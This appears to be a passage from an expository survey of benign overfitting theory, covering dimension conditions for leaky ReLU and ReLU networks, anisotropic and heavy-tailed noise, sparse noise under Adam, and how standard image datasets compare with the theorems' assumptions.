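*Benign Overfitting in Leaky ReLU Networks with Moderate Input Dimension* (Karhadkar, George and colleagues, 2024) proves benign overfitting when d is only a constant times n. The data follow the additive model, with noise perpendicular to μ and exactly k flipped labels. The network has 2m neurons with leaky ReLU activation, max(z, αz) with 0 < α ≤ 1. Half the neurons have output weight +1 and half have −1, and only the first layer is trained. Training uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y_i f(x_i)), so an example stops affecting the weights once y_i f(x_i) reaches 1.

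They first show that training ends and leaves the weights small, with an argument adapted from the classical convergence proof for the perceptron. Let w* be the max-margin linear classifier for the training examples, so that y_i⟨w*, x_i⟩ ≥ 1 for all i. Let U count the updates, one for each example that contributes to a gradient step. An update moves every neuron by the learning rate η times its activation slope times ±x_i. All slopes are at least α, so each update raises the neurons' total inner product with w*, counted with the signs of their output weights, by at least 2ηmα. If η is small enough, each update adds at most 4η to the squared norm of the weights. For weights that start at zero, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

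2ηmαU ≤ ‖w*‖ √(2m · 4ηU).

The left side grows like U and the right side like √U, so U is at most 2‖w*‖²/(ηα²m). Training therefore stops with every example fitted, and the norm of all the weights together is at most √8‖w*‖/(α√m). Karhadkar and colleagues call this property approximate margin maximization. Small nonzero initial weights only change the constants. The property holds for any linearly separable training set, and the proof uses no concentration bound.

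The singular values then limit the length of w*. Set σ_p = 1 and suppose that every eigenvalue of G is between d/2 and 3d/2. The vector μ/‖μ‖² gives y_i⟨w, x_i⟩ = 1 for the correctly labelled examples and −1 for the flipped ones. Some combination ζ of the noise vectors has inner product y_i with the noise vector of each flipped example and zero with all the others, and its squared length is at most 2k/d. The vector μ/‖μ‖² + 2ζ then gives exactly 1 for every example, so

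‖w*‖² ≤ 1/‖μ‖² + 8k/d.

The rest of the argument is easiest to follow for the linear classifier w* itself. Write w* = aμ/‖μ‖² + z with z perpendicular to μ, so that a is the response to the signal. If a were below 1/2, the noise would have to contribute at least 1/2 on each of the n − k correctly labelled examples. Adding up the squares gives

(n − k)/4 ≤ Σ_i ⟨ξ_i, z⟩² ≤ (3d/2)‖z‖² ≤ 3d/(2‖μ‖²) + 12k.

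If k is a small enough fraction of n and ‖μ‖² is at least a large enough constant times d/n, this is impossible, so a is at least 1/2. Memorizing all n examples would then take a longer vector than learning the signal and memorizing only the k flipped ones. The middle inequality holds for every z, no matter how z depends on the noise, so the proof doesn't need to bound the cross terms of individual examples.

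On a new example, the noise response is Gaussian with standard deviation ‖z‖, so the classifier errs with probability at most exp(−a²/(2‖z‖²)). The quantity a²/(2‖z‖²) is at least of order min(‖μ‖², d/k). In the running example with d = 10,700, ‖μ‖ = 20 and four flipped labels, these inequalities imply an error below 10⁻⁹ on correctly labelled test examples.

For the leaky ReLU network, Karhadkar and colleagues assume that k is at most a constant times α²n and that ‖μ‖² is at least of order σ_p²d/k. The test error is then at most

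exp(−cα²d/k)

for some constant c > 0. The width m does not appear, and the proof does not count active neurons.

They also prove a lower bound of exp(−Cd/(αk)) on the error, once k exceeds a constant that depends on α and δ. A classifier fits a flipped example only if its response to the noise overrides its response to the signal, so a classifier that responds more strongly to the signal also needs a larger noise component. Lengthening the signal therefore cannot push the error below this bound. If d and k both grow in proportion to n, the error stays above a positive constant. The error can go to zero only if d grows faster than k, but d need not grow like n².

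### What the linear condition gives up

The linear theorem covers stronger signals than the quadratic ones, so it does not simply replace them. It requires ‖μ‖ to be at least of order σ_p√(d/k), while the quadratic theorems require ‖μ‖ to be at most of order σ_p√(d/n). Since k is smaller than n, the two ranges do not overlap, apart from constants. When the signal is as strong as the linear theorem requires, the losses on flipped examples can be much larger than those on the other examples, which would break the loss-ratio induction. Karhadkar and colleagues avoid this problem because they never compare the losses of different examples.

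They prove that the test error is at least 1/8 if the signal norm ‖μ‖ is below a constant times α^{3/2}σ_p. Their theorems do not cover signal norms between this level and σ_p√(d/k). Kou and colleagues' threshold for the patch model, of order σ_p(d/n)^{1/4}, falls in this gap. If d and k are both proportional to n, the two ends of the gap differ only by a constant factor, but the gap widens as d/n increases.

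The leaky activation is essential to the proof. As α approaches zero, the permitted fraction of flipped labels shrinks to zero and the bound on the weights grows without limit. With the standard ReLU, the slope can be zero for every neuron, so an update might not move any of them. The result also depends on the hinge loss and the fixed output layer. The training data must be linearly separable, which is automatic for this model when d ≥ n but can fail in lower dimensions.

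### A quadratic condition from the training dynamics

Dana and colleagues also control a matrix norm rather than individual overlaps, yet their convergence theorem for ReLU networks needs

d ≥ C(n² + n log(1/ε)),

where ε is the failure probability. Let E be the off-diagonal part of the Gram matrix of their inputs, and let ‖E‖ be its largest eigenvalue in absolute value. They assume that

‖E‖ < (x_min²/√n) · (y_min/y_max),

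where x_min is the smallest input length and y_min and y_max are the smallest and largest absolute values of the target outputs. For Gaussian inputs of typical length 1, ‖E‖ is about 2√(n/d). Even if all the targets have the same size, d must therefore exceed about 4n², or 640,000 in the running example.

The factor 1/√n comes from the training dynamics. For each example i, the proof follows the neuron that responds most strongly to x_i among those whose output weight has the right sign. If this response fell to zero, the network could lose its last useful active neuron for the example. While the neuron is active on x_i, its response changes at a rate proportional to

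r_i‖x_i‖² + Σ_k r_k⟨x_k, x_i⟩,

where r_k is the target minus the current output, and the sum runs over the other examples on which the neuron is active. The proof bounds this sum by ‖E‖ times the length of the vector of all the errors r_k. Since the loss never increases, that length stays below its initial value, which is typically about √n times the size of a target. So ‖E‖ must be below a constant over √n to keep the sum smaller than the example's own term.

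This bound allows all the errors to be aligned against the same example. In the worst case, r_k is proportional to ⟨x_k, x_i⟩, and the sum is of order n/√d, the same order as the sum of absolute overlaps. Bounding a matrix norm therefore removes the logarithm from the condition but leaves it quadratic. Karhadkar and colleagues avoid the extra √n because their proof uses only the sum of squared responses over all the examples. They also don't need to keep a particular neuron active, since a leaky ReLU always has a positive slope.

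Dana and colleagues give an example in which strong overlaps do no harm. Their proof also covers the 2d inputs in d dimensions that consist of an orthogonal basis and the negatives of its vectors. The cosine between x and −x is −1, but this does no harm because no ReLU neuron is active on both. The argument fails if the vectors are only nearly opposite, which Dana and colleagues describe as a weakness of the proof.

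### Fitting more examples than dimensions

To see how many examples such networks can fit in practice, Dana and colleagues trained 500 of them with 100-dimensional inputs on 2,500 to 3,500 examples, with 25 runs for each sample size. The condition d > 4n² would allow only four examples in 100 dimensions. Each network had 38 or 39 neurons. The inputs had random directions and lengths between 1 and 2, and the targets were random numbers with absolute values between 1 and 2.

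Training was very likely to succeed with up to 2,900 examples and almost never succeeded with 3,100 or more. In further experiments with 30 neurons and 10 to 100 dimensions, the largest sample size the networks could fit grew in proportion to the number of dimensions. Adding neurons also raised this limit, but less than proportionally.

With 3,000 inputs in 100 dimensions, the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix is zero, so the singular-value argument does not apply either. These networks can fit the data because they are nonlinear and have many weights. A network with 39 neurons has 3,939 weights, about a third more than the number of examples at the transition.

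Above the transition, the networks that failed did so narrowly, with a remaining loss of about 0.6% of its initial value. That corresponds to about 20 unfitted examples out of 3,000, not one as Dana and colleagues say, because a single unfitted example would leave only about 0.03%. They counted a run as a failure if it had not reached a set loss within a fixed training time, so some of these networks may have been slow to train rather than unable to fit the data.

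The experiment suggests that gradient descent can fit a number of examples proportional to d, which Dana and colleagues name as a goal for future proofs. It provides no evidence about test error, because they did not measure it and the targets were independent of the inputs, so the network could not learn anything that would carry over to new examples. Fitting the data and predicting well can also require different dimensions. In Karhadkar and colleagues' theorems, the network fits every training label whenever d ≥ n, but for a given number of flipped labels, both bounds on the test error rise as d falls.

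## Noise that is not isotropic Gaussian

The bounds so far assume that the noise coordinates are Gaussian, are independent and have equal variance. Natural images violate all three assumptions. Neighboring pixels, for example, tend to be bright or dark together. Some of the bounds still hold without these assumptions if the dimension d is replaced by a different quantity.

### Unequal variances

Suppose that the noise is still Gaussian but has covariance matrix Σ, with eigenvalues λ_1, …, λ_d. In coordinates along the eigenvectors of Σ, the squared length of a noise vector is λ_1g_1² + … + λ_dg_d², where the g_j are independent standard Gaussians. Its mean is the trace tr Σ, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, and its variance is 2 tr Σ², twice the sum of their squares. The calculation behind Laurent and Massart's bounds carries over. For any x > 0, the squared length lies between

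tr Σ − 2√(x tr Σ²) and tr Σ + 2√(x tr Σ²) + 2x‖Σ‖

except with probability at most 2e^{−x}, where ‖Σ‖ is the largest eigenvalue.

This argument needs Gaussian noise, because rotating other kinds of noise can make independent coordinates dependent. The squared length is then a quadratic form that also contains products of different coordinates. The Hanson–Wright inequality is a version of Bernstein's inequality for such forms. In the version that Vershynin proves, X has d independent, mean-zero coordinates with sub-Gaussian norms of at most K, and A is any fixed d by d matrix. Then

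P(|XᵀAX − E[XᵀAX]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−c min(t²/(K⁴‖A‖_F²), t/(K²‖A‖))),

where ‖A‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries of A and ‖A‖ is its largest singular value.

The proof treats the squares X_j² and the products X_jX_k separately. It applies Bernstein's inequality to the squares, which are independent. The products are dependent because each coordinate appears in many of them. The proof therefore decouples them, replacing the second factor in each product with a coordinate of an independent copy X′, which introduces a factor of 4 in the exponent of the moment generating function. With X′ fixed, the form is linear in X, so the sub-Gaussian bound lets us replace X with a Gaussian vector, and then X′ in the same way. Rotating the two Gaussian vectors turns the form into a sum of independent products s_jg_jg′_j, where the s_j are the singular values of A. The isotropic bound on inner products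 involved the same kind of sum.

Now let ξ = Σ^{1/2}X, where the coordinates of X have variance 1. The squared length of ξ is XᵀΣX, so we can take A = Σ. For a deviation of ε tr Σ, the exponent is

−c min(ε²d₂/K⁴, εd_∞/K²), with d₂ = (tr Σ)²/tr Σ² and d_∞ = tr Σ/‖Σ‖.

These two effective dimensions replace d. Both equal d if all the variances are equal. In general, d_∞ ≤ d₂ ≤ d and d₂ ≤ d_∞². Moderate deviations depend on d₂, and large ones on d_∞.

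The inner product of two noise vectors has standard deviation √(tr Σ²), so it is typically about 1/√d₂ times the squared length. For Gaussian noise, the inner product divided by tr Σ is at most √(2x/d₂) + x/d_∞ with probability at least 1 − 2e^{−x}.

For example, if the noise has variance 100 in 10 directions and variance 1 in 9,000 others, then tr Σ is 10,000 and tr Σ² is 109,000, so d₂ is about 917 and d_∞ is 100. The table compares this noise with isotropic noise of the same total variance, for n = 400 and a failure probability of 0.01/3 for each range or bound.

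| | Unequal variances | Equal variances |
|---|---|---|
| Number of dimensions d | 9,010 | 9,010 |
| d₂ | 917 | 9,010 |
| d_∞ | 100 | 9,010 |
| Squared lengths | 7,676 to 14,802 | 9,258 to 10,769 |
| Bound on inner products | 3,840 | 659 |

The ten directions hold only a tenth of the total variance, but they raise the bound on the inner products almost sixfold. Isotropic noise in about 340 dimensions would have the same ratio of inner product to squared length.

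The overlap of the noise with the signal, ⟨ξ, μ⟩, has variance μᵀΣμ. This depends on the direction of μ, so neither effective dimension describes it. In the example with ‖μ‖ = 10, the standard deviation of the overlap is ‖μ‖²/10 if μ lies along a direction of variance 1, and ‖μ‖² if μ lies along a direction of variance 100.

### Two conditions for ReLU regression

Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, state their assumptions in terms of d₂ and d_∞, defined as above. They train one or two ReLU neurons with the squared loss on inputs with covariance Σ. The labels can be any numbers with absolute values between y_min and y_max. They require

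d₂ ≥ C²n²(y_max/y_min)² and d_∞ ≥ Cn^{1.5}(y_max/y_min).

Both conditions come from a single bound on the Gram matrix G of the inputs. The grid argument from the isotropic case, with its 9ⁿ directions, now gives

‖G/tr Σ − I‖ ≤ C max(√(n/d₂), n/d_∞).

As in Dana and colleagues' proof, the product of this deviation and the length of the error vector must be smaller than y_min. That length can be of order √n·y_max, so the first term in the maximum gives a condition with n² and the second gives one with n^{1.5}. If all the variances are equal, the condition on d₂ implies the other one, and we recover the quadratic condition.

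Otherwise the second condition matters, because d₂ ≥ n² guarantees only that d_∞ ≥ n. Ignoring constants, the second condition limits each direction to 1/n^{1.5} of the total variance, which is 1/8,000 for 400 examples. In the example above, each of the ten strong directions holds 1/100 of the total variance and adds an eigenvalue of about 40,000 to the Gram matrix, four times the typical squared length.

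Lai and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, one gradient step determines which neuron fits which examples, provided every neuron starts with small weights and is active on every example. With two neurons of opposite sign, one fits the positive labels and the other the negative ones. The final weights are within a distance of order √(n/tr Σ) of the smallest weights that fit the data. Lai and colleagues describe this as very close, but if both signs are common and the labels are of similar size, the smallest weights have a norm of the same order. The gap therefore shrinks as tr Σ grows, but not relative to the size of the weights.

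### Sub-Gaussian coordinates

For independent sub-Gaussian coordinates, the Hanson–Wright inequality gives the same bounds as for Gaussian ones, apart from constants that depend on K. However, the inner product ⟨ξ, μ⟩ is no longer exactly Gaussian, so we have to bound it with the general Hoeffding inequality. The direction of a noise vector also need not be uniform on the sphere or independent of its length.

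The constants can improve. If every coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal probability, every squared length is exactly d. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds all the inner products by √(2d log(6n²/δ)), with no extra term.

The assumption that coordinates are independent is harder to drop. If a standard Gaussian vector is multiplied by √2 or 0, depending on a coin toss, its covariance is still the identity and every projection is still sub-Gaussian, but half of the noise vectors are zero, so no filter can memorize them. Vershynin shows that, even without independence, a sub-Gaussian vector is longer than CK(√d + t) with probability at most e^{−t²}. The training proofs also need a matching lower bound on the length, but the coin-toss example shows that this bound can fail without independence.

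### Heavier tails

Okudo and Kobayashi (2024), in *Benign Overfitting under Learning Rate Conditions for α Sub-exponential Inputs*, extend Chatterji and Long's analysis of linear classifiers to coordinates whose tails fall like exp(−t^α/c), where 0 < α ≤ 2. The case α = 2 is sub-Gaussian, and smaller values mean heavier tails. The conditions become

d ≥ C max(n‖μ‖², n²(log(n/δ))^{2/α}) and ‖μ‖ ≥ C(log(n/δ))^{1/α}.

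The first condition changes because they bound the inner products of the noise vectors by a constant times √d·(log(n/δ))^{1/α}. In the running example, log(n/δ) is 10.6. Lowering α from 2 to 1 therefore multiplies the required dimension by 10.6, and lowering it from 2 to 1/2 multiplies the dimension by about 1,190, not counting any change in C.

Much of this increase is avoidable. An inner product is a sum of d independent terms, and for terms with tails like these an extension of Bernstein's inequality bounds the sum by a constant times

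√(d log(n/δ)) + (log(n/δ))^{2/α}.

The first part is the same as for Gaussian noise. The second part comes from a few extreme terms and does not grow with d. With this bound, Chatterji and Long's loss-ratio argument requires d to be at least a constant times the largest of n‖μ‖², n² log(n/δ) and n(log(n/δ))^{2/α}. For α = 1 and a short signal, the running example needs no more dimensions than in the sub-Gaussian case, ignoring constants. For α = 1/2, it needs about 5 million dimensions instead of 2 billion, also ignoring constants.

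The condition on the signal length is harder to relax, and it now depends on the direction of μ, which made no difference with isotropic Gaussian noise. If μ has only one non-zero coordinate, ⟨ξ, μ⟩ is ‖μ‖ times a single heavy-tailed coordinate, and the largest of n such values can be of order ‖μ‖(log n)^{1/α}. If μ is spread over many coordinates, the inner product is closer to Gaussian and a shorter signal is enough.

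In a simulation, Okudo and Kobayashi fitted maximum-margin classifiers to 200 examples, with 5% of the labels wrong and α as low as 1/4. The test error settled near 5% as the dimension rose to 1,500. The condition would require 40,000 dimensions, even without the logarithm and with a constant of 1.

### Finite moments and unequal lengths

Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, assume only that the noise coordinates have a finite r-th moment, for some r between 2 and 4. They also multiply each noise vector by a random factor g, so the lengths can differ widely. With only finite moments, the probability of a deviation larger than t may fall as slowly as a power of t. A bound that holds for all n examples at once is then looser by a power of n instead of a logarithmic factor, as with Chebyshev's inequality.

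For isotropic covariance and wrong labels, they prove benign overfitting when ‖μ‖ is much larger than (d/n)^{1/4} and d is at least of order

max(n^{(4 + (1 + 2/ℓ)r)/(2(r − 2))}, n^{1 + 8/r + 2/ℓ}),

where ℓ is the number of finite moments of g. If g is bounded, this means n³ for r = 4 and n^{3.67} for r = 3. The exponent grows without limit as r approaches 2. If the coordinates are Gaussian and only the lengths vary, d of order n^{2 + 2/ℓ} is enough, so a bounded g brings back the quadratic condition.

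The lengths can differ because the proof divides each noise vector by its own length and requires only the resulting unit vectors to be nearly perpendicular. To fit example i, the classifier needs a coefficient of about y_i/‖ξ_i‖² on ξ_i, which adds about 1/‖ξ_i‖² to the squared norm of the weights. Memorizing shorter noise vectors therefore increases the norm more, so Hashimoto and colleagues have to assume that 1/g has more than two finite moments. They analyze only the maximum-margin classifier that gradient descent converges to, so they don't need the nearly equal lengths that Kou and colleagues use to compare memorization speeds during training.

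If p is the probability of a wrong label, their bound on the test error exceeds p by at most a constant times

pn/d + 1/‖μ‖² + d/(n‖μ‖⁴).

The last term is the reciprocal of n‖μ‖⁴/d, the quantity that sets the threshold for the ReLU network. The error falls only as a power of this quantity, not exponentially, because the proof uses only the variance of the noise in a new example.

Practical classifiers usually learn a constant offset as well, called a bias term. This is equivalent to appending the number 1 to every input. Kondo (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term*, extends the analysis to this case. The appended feature adds 1 to every inner product between noise vectors, and because these additions all have the same sign, they cannot cancel. An n by n matrix of ones has an eigenvalue of n, so the normalized Gram matrix changes by about n/tr Σ when the lengths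 are similar. The proof needs this change to be below a constant over √n, so tr Σ must be at least of order n^{1.5}. Allowing for unusually short and long vectors raises the requirement to

tr Σ ≥ Cn^{1.5}(n/δ)^{2/k + 1/ℓ},

where k is the number of finite moments of 1/g, up to 4. With wrong labels, there is a further factor of 1/p. For isotropic covariance, the condition that Hashimoto and colleagues already impose is stricter, so Kondo finds that the bias term costs nothing extra. The same calculation applies to any noise with a non-zero mean b, which adds ‖b‖² to the average inner product.

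### Sparse noise

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks*, use a patch model in which most noise coordinates are zero. The signal vector has a single non-zero coordinate. Each noise vector has Gaussian values in s other randomly chosen coordinates, plus a small component in the opposite direction to the signal.

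Apart from that small component, the squared length has a chi-square distribution with s degrees of freedom, scaled by σ_p². It is about σ_p²s, so s replaces d in every bound on lengths. In the running example, with 289 non-zero coordinates, all 400 squared lengths would lie between 0.5σ_p²s and 1.5σ_p²s. The inner product of an initial filter with a noise vector is of order σ_0σ_p√s instead of σ_0σ_p√d.

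The inner product of two noise vectors still depends on the total dimension d. The vectors share s²/d non-zero coordinates on average, so their inner product has a standard deviation of about σ_p²s/√d. Dividing by the squared length gives about 1/√d, as for dense noise. But when s² is much smaller than d, the inner product is usually zero, and when the vectors do share a coordinate, its ratio to the squared length is about 1/s.

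The covariance of this sparse noise is almost a multiple of the identity, so d₂ and d_∞ are both close to d, even though the vectors' lengths concentrate as if there were only s dimensions. Effective dimensions computed from the covariance can therefore overstate how tightly lengths concentrate when most coordinates of each vector are zero.

Tang and colleagues set s to be of order √d/n². By a union bound over pairs, the probability that any two noise vectors share a coordinate is then at most about n²s²/(2d), or 1/(2n²) if the constant is 1. The random parts are exactly perpendicular with high probability, so the proof has no cross terms from them. This requires a dimension of order s²n⁴, which is about 2 × 10¹⁵ for 289 non-zero coordinates and 400 examples.

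Noise vectors with disjoint coordinates suit an analysis of Adam, which moves every weight by roughly a fixed amount η in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. One such step on the full data raises a filter's response to a noise vector by η times the sum of the vector's absolute coordinates, which is of order ηsσ_p, and raises its response to the signal by at most about η. Tang and colleagues take σ_p² to be about 1/s, up to logarithms, so the filter memorizes noise about √s times faster than it learns the signal, and large-batch training ends with a test error near one half. With small batches, each noise coordinate receives a gradient only when its example is in the batch. Between those steps, weight decay shrinks the weights and erases what the filter has memorized. The signal receives a gradient at every step, and the test error goes to zero.

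### Comparison with image data

Common image datasets fall far short of d ≥ n². In the table, d is the number of pixel values per image, and the last column is a lower bound on how much a typical image overlaps with the others.

| Dataset | Training images n | Pixel values d | Largest n with n² ≤ d | Sum of squared cosines with all other images, on average at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 60,000 | 784 | 28 | 75.5 |
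| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3,072 | 55 | 15.3 |
| SVHN | 73,257 | 3,072 | 55 | 22.8 |
| ImageNet-1K, at 224 × 224 pixels | 1,281,167 | 150,528 | 387 | 7.5 |

The limits in the fourth column are too high because they leave out constants and logarithms. Under the explicit condition for linear classifiers and Gaussian noise, d ≥ 32n² log(6n²/δ), the limit for ImageNet falls from 387 images to 19.

The last column holds for any distribution of the images. If all n images are scaled to length 1, their Gram matrix has trace n and at most d non-zero eigenvalues, so its squared entries add up to at least n²/d. Subtracting the diagonal leaves a sum of squared cosines that averages at least n/d − 1 per image. No cosine exceeds 1 in absolute value, so the sum of absolute cosines has the same lower limit. The proofs based on row sums require that sum to be below a constant, typically less than 1. A noise patch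 contains only part of an image, so its dimension is smaller and the lower limit is higher.

All four datasets also violate the weaker condition d ≥ n. Correlations between pixels reduce the effective dimensions further. The direction of greatest variance holds exactly 1/d_∞ of the total variance, so if it held 10%, d_∞ would be 10 at any resolution. Raw pixel values are never negative, so all images share a mean component of the kind Kondo analyzes, though subtracting the average image removes it.

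The tails do not look Gaussian either. Okudo and Kobayashi trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN and estimated how fast the tails of the middle-layer features decay. On some datasets, many features had heavier tails than a Gaussian. The estimates cover whole features, including any information about the label, so they are only indirect evidence about noise.

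Tang and colleagues argue that the model's single signal patch and single noise patch isolate the competition between learning features and memorizing noise. Like other defenders of the model, they do not claim that it describes images accurately, but they see a rough likeness to image networks, in which the useful features are localized and the activations are sparse. They expect similar results with more patches and denser noise.

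On this view, the theorems should predict which changes to training help, even where their conditions on d fail. Tang and colleagues tested this with two standard image networks on CIFAR-10. As predicted, the test error rose sharply once the batch size passed a threshold. Adam's error also jumped when the weight decay exceeded 0.05, whereas AdamW, a variant that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, worked with values up to 0.5. These results fit the proposed mechanism, but large batches could also raise the error for other reasons. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that some modern vision networks do well with large batches, contrary to the theory, and suggest that architecture and normalization may explain the difference.
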